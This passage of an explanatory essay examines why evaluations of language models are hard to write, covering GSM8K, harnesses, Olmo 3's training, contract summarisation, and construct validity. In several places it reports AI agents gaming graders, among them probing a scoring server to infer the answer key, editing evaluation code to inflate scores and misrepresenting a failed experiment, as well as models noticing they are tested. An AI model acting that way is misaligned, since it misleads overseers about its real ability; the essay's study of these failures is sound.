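# Why good evaluations for language models are hard to write

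## What is an evaluation, and what does it do while a model is trained?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. People use language models to answer questions, write software and do office work. Nobody can tell what a model can do by looking at the billions of numbers inside it, so developers test it. An evaluation, or eval, is a test made up of a set of tasks and rules for grading the model's answers and combining the grades into a score. A benchmark is an evaluation published so that different groups can compare their models on it.

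Developers run evaluations throughout training and use the scores to decide what to do next, so a flaw in the test can lead to a flaw in the model.

### One question, from prompt to score

GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths, is old and easy by present standards, but it is simple enough to show all the parts of an evaluation clearly. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues had people write about 8,500 problems, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). They estimated, from how often their workers agreed on the answers, that fewer than 2% of the problems had serious faults.

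In one of the problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The question is how much she makes per day. She sells nine eggs, so the answer is $18. The question and its condition for success make up a task, and the stored answer, 18, is part of the answer key.

The harness is the software that puts the question to the model. One version is Inspect Evals' *GSM8K*, written for Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute. It presents the question about Janet's ducks with instructions to solve the problem step by step and finish with a line containing the word ANSWER, a colon and the result. By default it also puts ten solved problems before the question, a technique called few-shot prompting, to give the model a pattern to follow. The grader, here a short piece of code, compares whatever the model writes after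 the colon with the key. An answer of 18 earns the point, and the working doesn't affect the score. The harness goes through all the test questions, of which there are 1,319 according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K*, and reports the share answered correctly. A model with 1,200 correct answers scores 91.0%.

Different people choose these details differently. *Your First Task*, the guide to lm-evaluation-harness, another widely used harness, gives a sample configuration for GSM8K that has no instruction to reason step by step and stops the model's output at the first blank line. A model that puts blank lines between its steps would be cut off before it gave its answer.

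### Training data, test data and the stages of training

Besides the test questions, GSM8K has 7,473 problems for training. Dividing data this way is standard in machine learning. The model learns from training data, and developers use validation data to compare versions of the model and choose settings. Test data should not be used for training or for these choices, because picking the best of many versions by their scores on a set of questions favours whichever version happens to suit those questions.

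Training a modern model takes several stages. Most companies say little about theirs, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents how the Allen Institute for AI trained one family of models, including the data and the discarded attempts. The larger model has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, which took about 45 days, it learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over 5.5 trillion tokens, most of them from web pages and academic documents. Midtraining followed, using 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected text, much of it maths, code and questions with answers. This took a day and a half. The model then trained on long documents for one more day. The result was a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

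Post-training trains a base model to answer requests, and here it took about nine days. The model first learned to imitate good answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse ones. Finally, it was trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic grader's score determines its reward. Increasingly, the same code that runs evaluations also does this grading.

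Throughout training, the developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and they can run an evaluation on any of them. *How2Everything* (2026) reports scores on a test of how-to instructions for checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model from the same institute. The score rose from 0.09 at step 9,000 to 10.43 at the end of pretraining, then to 22.29 after midtraining, a short stage that added more points than all of pretraining.

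### Getting an answer out of a model

A base model makes an awkward examinee. Ask it a question and it may well continue with another question. Many older evaluations therefore do not let the model write anything. The harness supplies the question and a few possible answers, computes how probable the model makes each answer as a continuation, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the calculation. If $x$ is the question and an answer $a$ consists of the tokens $y_0, \dots, y_{m-1}$, then

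$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

and the model's choice is the answer with the highest sum. No term in the sum is ever above zero, so long answers tend to lose to short ones. For that reason some harnesses divide by the length of the answer, in tokens or in bytes, and that can change which answer wins.

The method gives the same result every time, and the model cannot fail by answering in the wrong format. But it needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. The evaluator must also choose which probabilities to compare. Biderman and colleagues ran an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The model scored 72.4% when the harness compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. When the harness instead listed the options with letters and compared the probabilities of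 the letters, the score fell to 26.5%, about what guessing among four options would give. It seems the model had the knowledge but could not handle the lettered format.

The other older method, used in the GSM8K example, is to let the model write a response and then extract the answer from it. This is closer to how people use models. In his lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert, one of the Olmo 3 developers, says this method became standard for post-trained models in about 2024.

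Evaluations can also test agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, for example by running a command or editing a file, looking at the result, and continuing from there. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial, the full record of the attempt the transcript, and the state in which the agent leaves its surroundings the outcome. A flight-booking agent may say at the end of its transcript that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, so a grader should check the database. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problem reports in open-source Python projects, also grades the outcome. Its grader runs the project's own tests, and a repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. When no program can judge the result, such as the tone of a reply to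 an angry customer, another model or a person has to grade it.

In such tasks, the harness also provides the tools and controls how much of the earlier work the model still sees. The score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Lambert cites an extreme case from the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% in one environment with no harness and 97.1% with a hand-built one.

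### What developers do with the scores

Evaluation scores informed nearly every decision in the development of Olmo 3, beginning with the choice of training text. Pretraining text comes from many sources, and testing different proportions at full size would be too expensive. Ettinger and colleagues instead trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mix, and evaluated them all on the same set of tasks. For each task they fitted a formula that predicted the score from the proportions, then searched for the mix with the best predicted average. Models this small do no better than chance on many maths, code and multiple-choice questions, so right-or-wrong scores on those questions could not have shown which mix was better. They instead used the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, because it starts to improve much earlier.

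They also tried swapping the evaluations. When the set leaned towards coding, the procedure produced a mix that was good for coding, and likewise for sets that leaned towards maths or general questions. The choice of evaluations therefore partly determined the model's training data.

For midtraining, the institute's researchers tested 25 sources of maths data in 80 short training runs. In a standard run, half the text came from the candidate source and half from the web, and they compared the result with a run on web text alone. They kept five sources. One was a collection that the institute had generated for its previous model to improve mathematical ability, as measured by the GSM8K test set. In its trial run, it raised the GSM8K score by 38.2 points. Because the researchers were using GSM8K's test questions to guide development, the questions had become validation data under the textbook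 division into training, validation and test sets.

When evaluation scores conflict, developers still have to decide how much each one matters. A mix with extra maths, code and reasoning scored higher than the mix that the developers finally adopted on the maths evaluations (60.8 against 57.3), but lower on questions that call for a short written answer (65.9 against 73.1).

The developers also used evaluation scores to choose the settings of the training process. At the start of post-training they tried four learning rates (how far each step moves the parameters) in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about twelve more evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. They also used scores to choose the final version of the midtrained model. They had run midtraining twice with different random seeds, and the two resulting models scored 66.8 and 65.4 in maths. Averaging the parameters of the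 two gave a model that scored 69.7, which they kept. To check these choices, they set aside four benchmarks and did not run the model on them until its release.

Hill-climbing means repeatedly changing a model or its training to raise one particular score. According to Lambert, laboratories hill-climb on about 50 prioritised evaluations and publish a subset of them at the end. The number is best treated as an informed estimate, because it comes from a lecture slide without a breakdown and the companies do not release such lists. Lambert also points out that outsiders cannot tell which public benchmarks a laboratory held out and which it climbed. Still, the general picture fits the Olmo 3 record. If it is right, the results table in a release announcement leaves out many of the scores that shaped the model.

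### Two jobs for an evaluation

Whether a score is good depends on what the evaluation is for. Anthropic separates capability evaluations from regression evaluations. A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, and it should start with tasks the system mostly fails, so that the score has room to rise. A regression evaluation checks whether the system can still do what it did before. Its score should stay near 100%, and a drop is a sign that something has broken. Teams need both, because a change that helps with one kind of task can hurt another, as the maths-heavy mix did.

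When a team has worked on a capability evaluation long enough for most trials to succeed, Anthropic recommends moving its tasks into the regression suite and running them continuously.

GSM8K has become so easy that a leading laboratory could now use it for little besides checking whether a model has been damaged. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters on the benchmark's training problems, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. Extrapolating from models of several sizes, they estimated that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to reach 80% with this method. In 2025, the Olmo 3 base model scored 80.6% with about 300,000 times fewer parameters, though it had been trained on far more maths, some of it created with GSM8K in mind.

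### From exam questions to office work

Most benchmarks stop being useful once models score near the maximum, because the scores no longer distinguish one model from another. The kind of task has also changed as models have changed. Benchmarks for base models used exam questions, preceded by a few worked examples. The standard one is MMLU, which has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from free online sources, according to Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*. From about 2022, chat models were given questions without worked examples, and other models began to grade their open-ended replies. When models learned to reason at length before answering, specialists began writing the questions. For example, 61 people who had or were working towards doctorates wrote GPQA, a set of science questions meant to be too hard for a capable non-expert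 with a web browser. The newest evaluations consist of whole pieces of professional work. The experts who wrote the tasks for GDPVal had on average 14 years of experience in their industries, according to Lambert, and those who wrote the tasks for APEX had more than seven, at firms such as Goldman Sachs and McKinsey.

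## Why is writing an evaluation harder than training a model to score well on it?

Some people who train language models now think that testing them is the harder job. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), Lambert writes, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." He grants that raising scores is expensive, but thinks developers know much more clearly how to do that than how to make meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

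Yao's *The Second Half* (2025), an essay from his time at OpenAI, gives the history behind this view. For decades, inventing a training method took far more insight than making a benchmark, which meant turning something people already did, such as translation or chess, into a test. The methods also got the credit. Yao counted more than 160,000 citations for the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models, and about 1,300 for the report on the paper's main benchmark. He thinks that because a general training recipe now exists, deciding what to measure matters more than finding another way to train.

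The argument has four premises:

1. Someone training a model has a number to improve and a known recipe for improving it.
2. Someone writing an evaluation has no such number, because no score shows whether the test measures the right thing.
3. Training can absorb some bad examples, while a faulty evaluation misdirects every decision that developers base on it.
4. The evaluation has to cover abilities that no model has yet.

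### Summarising contracts, from both sides

Suppose a company wants its model to write better summaries of contracts for people who are about to sign them.

The training team can follow a recipe much like the one for Olmo 3. Lawyers, or a stronger model, write summaries of a few thousand contracts, and the model learns to imitate them. The model then writes several summaries of each contract, a grader scores them, and training makes summaries like the high-scoring ones more likely. The team tries a few learning rates and keeps the checkpoint with the best score. This may take weeks and several failed runs. But when a run fails, the score stays flat, so the engineers know to try something else.

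The easiest way to produce that score is to compare each summary with one that a lawyer wrote. The simplest form of ROUGE, an old and common measure, counts how many of the lawyer's words also appear in the model's summary. Say the lawyer summarised one clause in 18 words: "The lease renews for a year unless the tenant gives notice at least 90 days before it ends."

| Model's summary | Lawyer's words it contains | Correct? |
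|---|---|---|
| The lease renews for a year unless the tenant gives notice at most 90 days before it ends. | 17 of 18 (94%) | No |
| To move out, tell the landlord at least 90 days ahead, or you are bound for another year. | 7 of 18 (39%) | Yes |

A tenant who relied on the first summary could give notice too late and owe another year's rent. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) says that measures of this kind are inadequate for legal summaries because they don't account for paraphrases or factual accuracy, and it describes a move towards checking summaries fact by fact.

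Suppose a team is evaluating contract summaries. For each contract, a lawyer lists the facts that a summary must contain, and the grader counts how many appear. A model can get full marks by copying the whole contract, so the team sets a word limit. A model can also include every listed fact and invent another, so the team adds a check for claims that the contract does not support. Then somebody must decide whether leaving out the cap on damages is worse than leaving out the address for notices. That depends on the reader, since a tenant and a bank lending against the leased building need different summaries. None of these faults in the grading produces a low score, so the team has to find them by reading summaries and noticing where the score differs from the lawyer's judgment.

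Real projects of this kind are laborious. In *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025), researchers defined several classes of quality and set out to write summaries that met, almost met and failed each one. Legal experts, two of them fully qualified lawyers, then applied the classes to summaries of 100 judgments without knowing which of two systems had written each summary. They applied the classes fairly uniformly, which is good evidence that the classes are clear, though experts could agree on classes that leave out something readers need.

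SummEval, a test of news summaries, required a lot of reading. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) reports that the human-rated part has 1,600 summaries, from 16 systems and 100 articles, with ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance by three experts and five crowd workers. If all eight people rated every summary on all four qualities, they gave 51,200 ratings.

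### Raising a score

Yao's simple recipe is to pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, let it reason in words before it acts, and apply reinforcement learning. In his example, a clever new method for one task improves results by 5%, and then the next general model improves them by 30%, even though it wasn't designed for that task.

By 2026, AI agents could do much of the remaining work, provided that somebody gave them a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), set agents an open research problem from AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only labels for the training examples come from a weaker model that makes mistakes. They measured success as the "performance gap recovered":

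$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained with weak labels} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is calculated from scores on held-out test examples. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The researchers concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to "designing evals".

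Chen, Wen and Kirchner did something similar in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026) for ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth). An agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. Scores rose for all ten behaviours. For seven of them, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 experienced people, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

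People still chose the benchmarks, after looking through about 25 raw examples and 25 model responses from each candidate. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the researchers gave them three to five benchmarks for each behaviour, with different sources and framings.

Newer models also seem to help people more with this sort of work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, a task with a very clear metric. People with Claude Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to get as far as people with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight.

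However, a rising score is weaker evidence than it looks. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and gained half a point, which is within the noise (variation not caused by a difference in ability). Some agents had also exploited unlimited submissions to a scoring server. For the examples they were least sure of, they submitted one label and then the other, changing nothing else, and compared the scores. This revealed part of the answer key. None of the researchers had predicted this shortcut. In early runs of *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents train a base model to do well on a benchmark, one agent altered the evaluation framework's code to inflate its scores, and another downloaded a model that someone else had already trained.

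The first premise therefore holds for scoring well, which is easier than becoming better at the work. The test-writer's job is to design a test on which a model can score well only by becoming better at the work.

### What would show that the test is wrong?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI tested the same model on its own office work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The model met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees, and Hong, Burnham and Bye say in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that they would have rejected or sent back its work on every task. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the two newer models at the top of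 Epoch's benchmark index also fell short of Epoch's standard.

Epoch could not have found the gap by studying the benchmark scores, even if those scores were accurate for their own benchmarks. It had to collect its own tasks and grade the results against its own standards, which took more work than running most standard benchmarks.

One of those tasks was to run a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer, and then presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. People can easily make this mistake too. A broken test and a weak model can both produce a low score, and you have to read the transcripts to tell which one caused it.

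Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, thinks this difficulty discourages people more than it should. In *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too* (2025), he advises teams to start with perhaps five examples and crude metrics, and to improve the evaluation alongside the product. For a customer-service program that must issue a refund and write a polite message, a first version might check only the refund. Ng suggests testing the evaluation by comparing its scores with a skilled human's judgment. If the judge finds system A much better than system B, the evaluation should score A much higher. If the judge finds them about equal, the scores should be close. When the scores don't fit the judgment in either case, the team should fix the evaluation.

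This is a serious reply to the second premise because it provides the missing number, which is the share of comparisons on which the evaluation and the judge agree. The contract team could start with five leases, check only the renewal date, and occasionally ask a lawyer which of two versions of the model writes better summaries. They would probably catch the failure of ROUGE in an afternoon.

Still, every comparison takes some of the lawyer's time, whereas a training run can use thousands of automatic grades. Five examples are also very few. A model that gets 70% of such leases right will pass all five about one time in six, and pass two or fewer about as often. The check is also only as reliable as the judge, who may like a fluent summary and miss a wrong date in it. So test-writers do have something outside the test to guide them, but it is slow to produce, covers few examples and depends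 on human judgment.

*RSI Arena* (2026), a contest in which AI agents train language models, relied on the same kind of judgment. It named no target benchmark, to reduce the temptation to game one, and evaluated the finished models with blind comparisons by people as well as benchmark tests.

### How far a mistake spreads

The experiment by Wen and colleagues is also the best evidence here that training can succeed despite errors in the labels. Their student model learned from a teacher that was often wrong, and with the right method it did almost as well as a student trained on correct labels. But the researchers needed correct labels for the test examples to show this. If they had graded the student against the weak teacher's answers, they would have penalised it wherever it was right and the teacher was wrong.

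The premise goes too far, though, if it means that a test must be free of errors. Take questions with two possible answers, and let the key be wrong on a share $e$ of them, at random. A model that is right on a share $a$ of the questions then scores

$$s = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

If 5% of the answer key is wrong, models that would score 80% and 70% with a correct key score 77% and 68% instead. The gap shrinks from ten points to nine, but the better model still ranks first. Random errors do limited damage in a test, just as they do in training. Errors that favour one kind of answer are more damaging because they can rank the worse model first. ROUGE makes this kind of error when it gives higher scores to answers that reuse the lawyer's own words.

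Such an error does more damage in an evaluation than in training data. A bad batch of contracts harms one model, and a sound evaluation will reveal the problem. If the evaluation is unsound, the team will choose the wrong data, learning rate and checkpoint, and each choice will look like progress. Wei argues in *Successful language model evals* that deciding which evaluation to optimise is a key job of a team's leader.

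Chen and colleagues report a small example from their own work. They rejected any training method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, and one of their checks used 200 prompts from IFEval, a test of following instructions. All ten methods in their final results lowered the IFEval score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. All ten still passed, because with so few prompts the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

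Training and testing differ less in reinforcement learning. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that developers also use the automatic graders that score research agents to reward those agents during training, so a trick that a grader fails to detect corrupts the training as well. If a training set is built around a faulty grader, adding more examples does not reduce the problem.

### Testing for abilities that no model has yet

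A test of what models can already do is soon out of date, so people who write frontier benchmarks choose tasks that current models can't yet do. But if every model scores zero, the task may be too hard, the answer key may be wrong, or the harness may be broken, and it is hard to tell which without a successful attempt to examine. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the model they wanted to improve scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on it before training. A higher score left too little room to improve, and with a lower one they could not tell whether the model behaved badly or merely lacked some ability that the test required.

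Some new abilities undermine tests whose designers did not anticipate them. Older evaluations assumed that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn describes the first time his team saw a model suspect, unprompted, that it was being tested. In perhaps 1 or 2% of cases, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote something to the effect that this might be a test of whether it would abandon its goal. By August 2026, Chen and colleagues were measuring this awareness in their experiments on larger models and rejecting any training method that increased it.

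Yao worries more about test-writers' habits. When models master an exam, people write a harder one, and models trained with the same general recipe soon master that too. He would rather question what the exams have in common. Most evaluations make the model work alone until it finishes, although a person doing the same work would keep talking to the customer. They also treat tasks as independent, so they don't measure whether a model learns from earlier tasks, as a software engineer does when she gets faster by learning a company's code.

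This premise applies much less widely than the other three. It concerns people who want to track or steer the most capable models. A company checking that an update has not made its contract summaries worse is testing an ability it can already observe.

### The objection from cost

Writing an evaluation is not harder than training a model if "harder" means "more expensive", because training a leading model costs far more money and takes far more people than writing almost any test. Cottier's *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (2025) put the cost of thorough evaluation at millions a year, but training still costs more.

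People who say that evaluations are harder to write than to train for mean that a developer with money knows how to spend it on training. The labour is also getting cheaper. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour in model fees for an agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher.

Money can buy test tasks too. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues worked with 14 specialist suppliers to make the 206 tasks in their benchmark, GDPx (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). But the suppliers could not settle which work to include. The researchers chose fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government and real estate. They think it was a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as was done for GDPVal. A larger budget would not resolve that disagreement, because the two benchmarks measure different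 things and somebody has to decide which is worth measuring.

The objection is partly right. The training recipe is easy to follow now because researchers spent decades finding it, and a group without a strong base model, computing power and experienced engineers will find training much harder than writing an evaluation.

### Tasks that are easy to check

For many tasks, checking an answer is far easier than finding one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives the example of a sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but only moments to check. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, are about as hard to check as to do. For some tasks, checking is harder. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

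Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked. He expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five.

Wei also explains that much of the ease of checking comes from work someone did beforehand, so a task can be easy to check even though its test was hard to write. A competition maths problem is trivial to check if you have the answer key, and code is quick to check if somebody has written thorough test cases. The contract summaries meet hardly any of his conditions until a lawyer has listed the facts, decided which ones matter and ruled on the borderline cases. Writing the evaluation means doing this work,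 which is what makes the task easy to train on.

Mathematical proof comes closest to a real exception. Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language and accepts one only if every step follows. A developer can use it as a grader without asking a mathematician to read each proof. Someone must still make sure that the formal statement is the right one. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, concerns the equation

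$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

and holds that for every whole number $n$ above 2, no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy it. Write "for some $n$" where it should read "for every $n$", and a proof for $n = 3$, which Euler worked on in the eighteenth century, is enough. Lean would accept it, correctly, although it settles only the exponents that are multiples of 3.

But a mathematician can catch that slip by reading one line. Fermat wrote the theorem down in the 1630s, and nobody proved it until the 1990s. In cases like this, the claim that writing an evaluation is harder than training a model to score well on it is wrong, because setting the test is much easier than passing it. Benchmarks contain so many of these tasks that people may generalise from them too readily. Wei observes that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past decade meet his first four conditions, and Hong and colleagues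 list the preference for easily graded tasks as one reason why scores overstate models' usefulness at work.

### When the claim holds

Writing an evaluation is harder than training a model to score well on it when a capable model and a working training recipe already exist, and when people can recognise good work only by examining it closely. Both are true of summarising contracts, for example. The task is even harder if developers will train hard towards the score, because they will find faults in the evaluation that no one noticed while reading a few dozen summaries. It is also harder if the evaluation is meant for models that do not exist yet.

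Writing an evaluation is not always harder than training a model to score well on it. A product team that is choosing between two versions of a model and can easily consult a lawyer can follow Ng's advice and have a useful evaluation by the end of the day. The claim also fails when the goal is easy to state exactly but nobody knows how to reach it, as with an unproved conjecture.

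## How does one turn an ability into tasks that measure it?

Suppose a software company wants to know whether a coding agent is honest before giving it more work. Honesty can't be measured directly, so the company's evaluation team has to turn the concept into a score in several steps, and at each step it can lose part of what the company cares about.

The team first needs to define the ability it wants to measure. If it defines honesty as making true statements, for example, it will count lies and mistakes as the same fault. An agent that runs a program's tests, sees two of them fail and reports that they all passed is being dishonest, while a model that quotes last year's interest rate because its training data contains nothing newer is only mistaken.

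The definition determines a population of tasks, meaning all the situations in which the team wants to know how the agent behaves. These situations include progress reports, descriptions of code changes and replies to a manager who asks whether a job is finished. The team can test only a sample of them. An agent could correctly answer every trivia question about common misconceptions and still hide a failed test, so such questions are a poor substitute for these tasks, even though they are easy to collect and have definite answers.

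Then the team needs a metric, the rule that turns answers into a score. Suppose the metric is the share of statements in each report that are true. An agent that truthfully reports "I edited four files" and nothing else scores 100%, even though it left out the failures.

For tasks of this kind, Anthropic suggests checking that two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes. Two engineers might well disagree about the report on the four files. The disagreement would appear only in grading, but to settle it the team would have to return to the definition and decide whether leaving something out counts as dishonest.

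*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a similar chain, in which a benchmark's makers start from a phenomenon, represent it with a task, score the task with a metric and use the result to support a claim. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. People most easily go too far when they make the claim. A high score is good evidence that a model can do grade-school maths but much weaker evidence that it reasons well in general.

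### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem with personality tests, and in the 1950s they developed the idea of construct validity to judge them. A construct is a quality that nobody can measure directly, such as openness to new experience. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that people take it to measure. Validity depends on the claim as well as the test, so the same GSM8K score can support one conclusion but not another.

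Some of the evidence for validity comes from looking at the tasks. A test has face validity if it looks, at first sight, like a test of the right thing. It has content validity if it covers all the important parts of the construct. A test of honesty would lack content validity if it never gave the agent a mistake of its own to report. Ecological validity is how closely the tasks resemble the conditions in which people will use the model.

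Other evidence comes from comparing scores. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict later performance, for example if agents that pass the honesty test go on to write accurate reports at work. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those of tests of other abilities. If the honesty scores follow the scores of a general knowledge quiz almost exactly, the honesty test is probably measuring general knowledge.

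### How researchers build benchmarks in practice

Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark makers consider any of this. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini then screened out papers on unsuitable subjects, such as energy use, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read those, kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

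Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, such as those of "harmlessness". That leaves only about 41% of the papers with a definition that the field widely accepts.

The choice of tasks was weaker. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Researchers took all their tasks from easily available data in 12.3% of cases, and some of them in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, a mathematics competition that many benchmarks borrow from. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score therefore does not predict how well it handles large, awkward numbers, on which language models often fail.

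For scoring, 81.3% of the benchmark papers relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer. Only 16.0% used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare models, and 53.4% offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what they claimed.

These figures are approximate. Two reviewers each coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences, and everything since 2024. Still, the gap between the share of papers with a definition and the share with a statistical test is too wide for coding errors to explain.

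The review ends with eight recommendations. Bean and colleagues tried them out on GSM8K, which makes it easier to see what each one demands.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | It has a clear definition, but the problems mix reading comprehension with logic, and nobody measured the two separately |
| Measure only that phenomenon | A model can also fail through bad arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues gave theirs a calculator, but the benchmark does not include one |
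| Choose representative tasks | The writers worked from varied prompts and people checked the results, but there are no reworded versions of the questions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The problem does not arise, because all the questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | There is no held-out set, and models do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind |
| Compare models with statistics | The sample is large, and the paper gives standard deviations over several runs |
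| Analyse the errors | The paper has no such analysis |
| Justify the construct validity | The paper compares GSM8K with earlier sets of maths problems, but does not discuss how such problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school maths. So a benchmark can fail to follow several of the recommendations and still be useful, as long as people limit their claims to what its tasks cover.

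### Do tests of the same ability agree?

Few benchmark papers test convergent and discriminant validity with numbers, partly because doing so requires scores from many models on many tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses public leaderboard results for 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles. In one set, the model has to keep track of objects as people swap them, and in another it has to recognise sarcasm.

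Models that scored high on one of the 19 sets tended to score high on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. The sets may all measure one ability, or the correlation may mostly reflect bigger models doing better at nearly everything. After Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict, the average correlation was still 0.48.

To find out which abilities might lie behind the scores, social scientists use a latent factor model, a formula that explains many observed scores by a few unobserved quantities:

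$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ is the list of one model's 19 scores, $f$ is a shorter list of its abilities, $L$ records how much each set of tasks depends on each ability, and $e$ is the error specific to each set, such as error caused by confusing instructions. If two sets test logic, they should have high values in $L$ for the same ability (convergent validity), and a set that tests something else should have a low value for that ability (discriminant validity).

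Kearns changed this formula in two ways. One change lets the abilities depend on the model's number of parameters, $n$:

$$f = w \log n + \varepsilon$$

where $w$ says how fast each ability grows with size and $\varepsilon$ is whatever size does not explain. The other change replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, since the weakest models still score what guessing would give them and the best cannot go above 100%.

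With the ordinary formula, a single ability accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained, and it was closely related to size. With both the S-shaped curve and the term for size, the three largest abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns describes the first as mainly counting and simple parsing, the second as reasoning and a feel for meaning, and the third as keeping track of things over several steps. A version with the curve but no term for size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so it seems that the curve broke up the dominant ability and the term for size contributed little. The thesis nevertheless presents the dominant ability in the ordinary model as a stand-in for size.

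A list of abilities is more convincing if it can predict results on a new test. Kearns left out one set of tasks at a time and estimated the abilities from the other 18. He then used the scores of the bottom 80% of models on the omitted set to predict the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for an earlier method and 3.561 for a prediction from model size alone. The improvement on the earlier method was not statistically significant ($p = 0.637$), and about 70% of it came from a single set of tasks. The thesis gives a workable way to check whether tests agree in the right pattern, but it does not establish that these particular abilities exist.

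The agreement could also come from the shared format. All 19 sets are multiple choice in the leaderboard's version, so models that handle multiple choice well would do better on all of them.

### Right answers without the question

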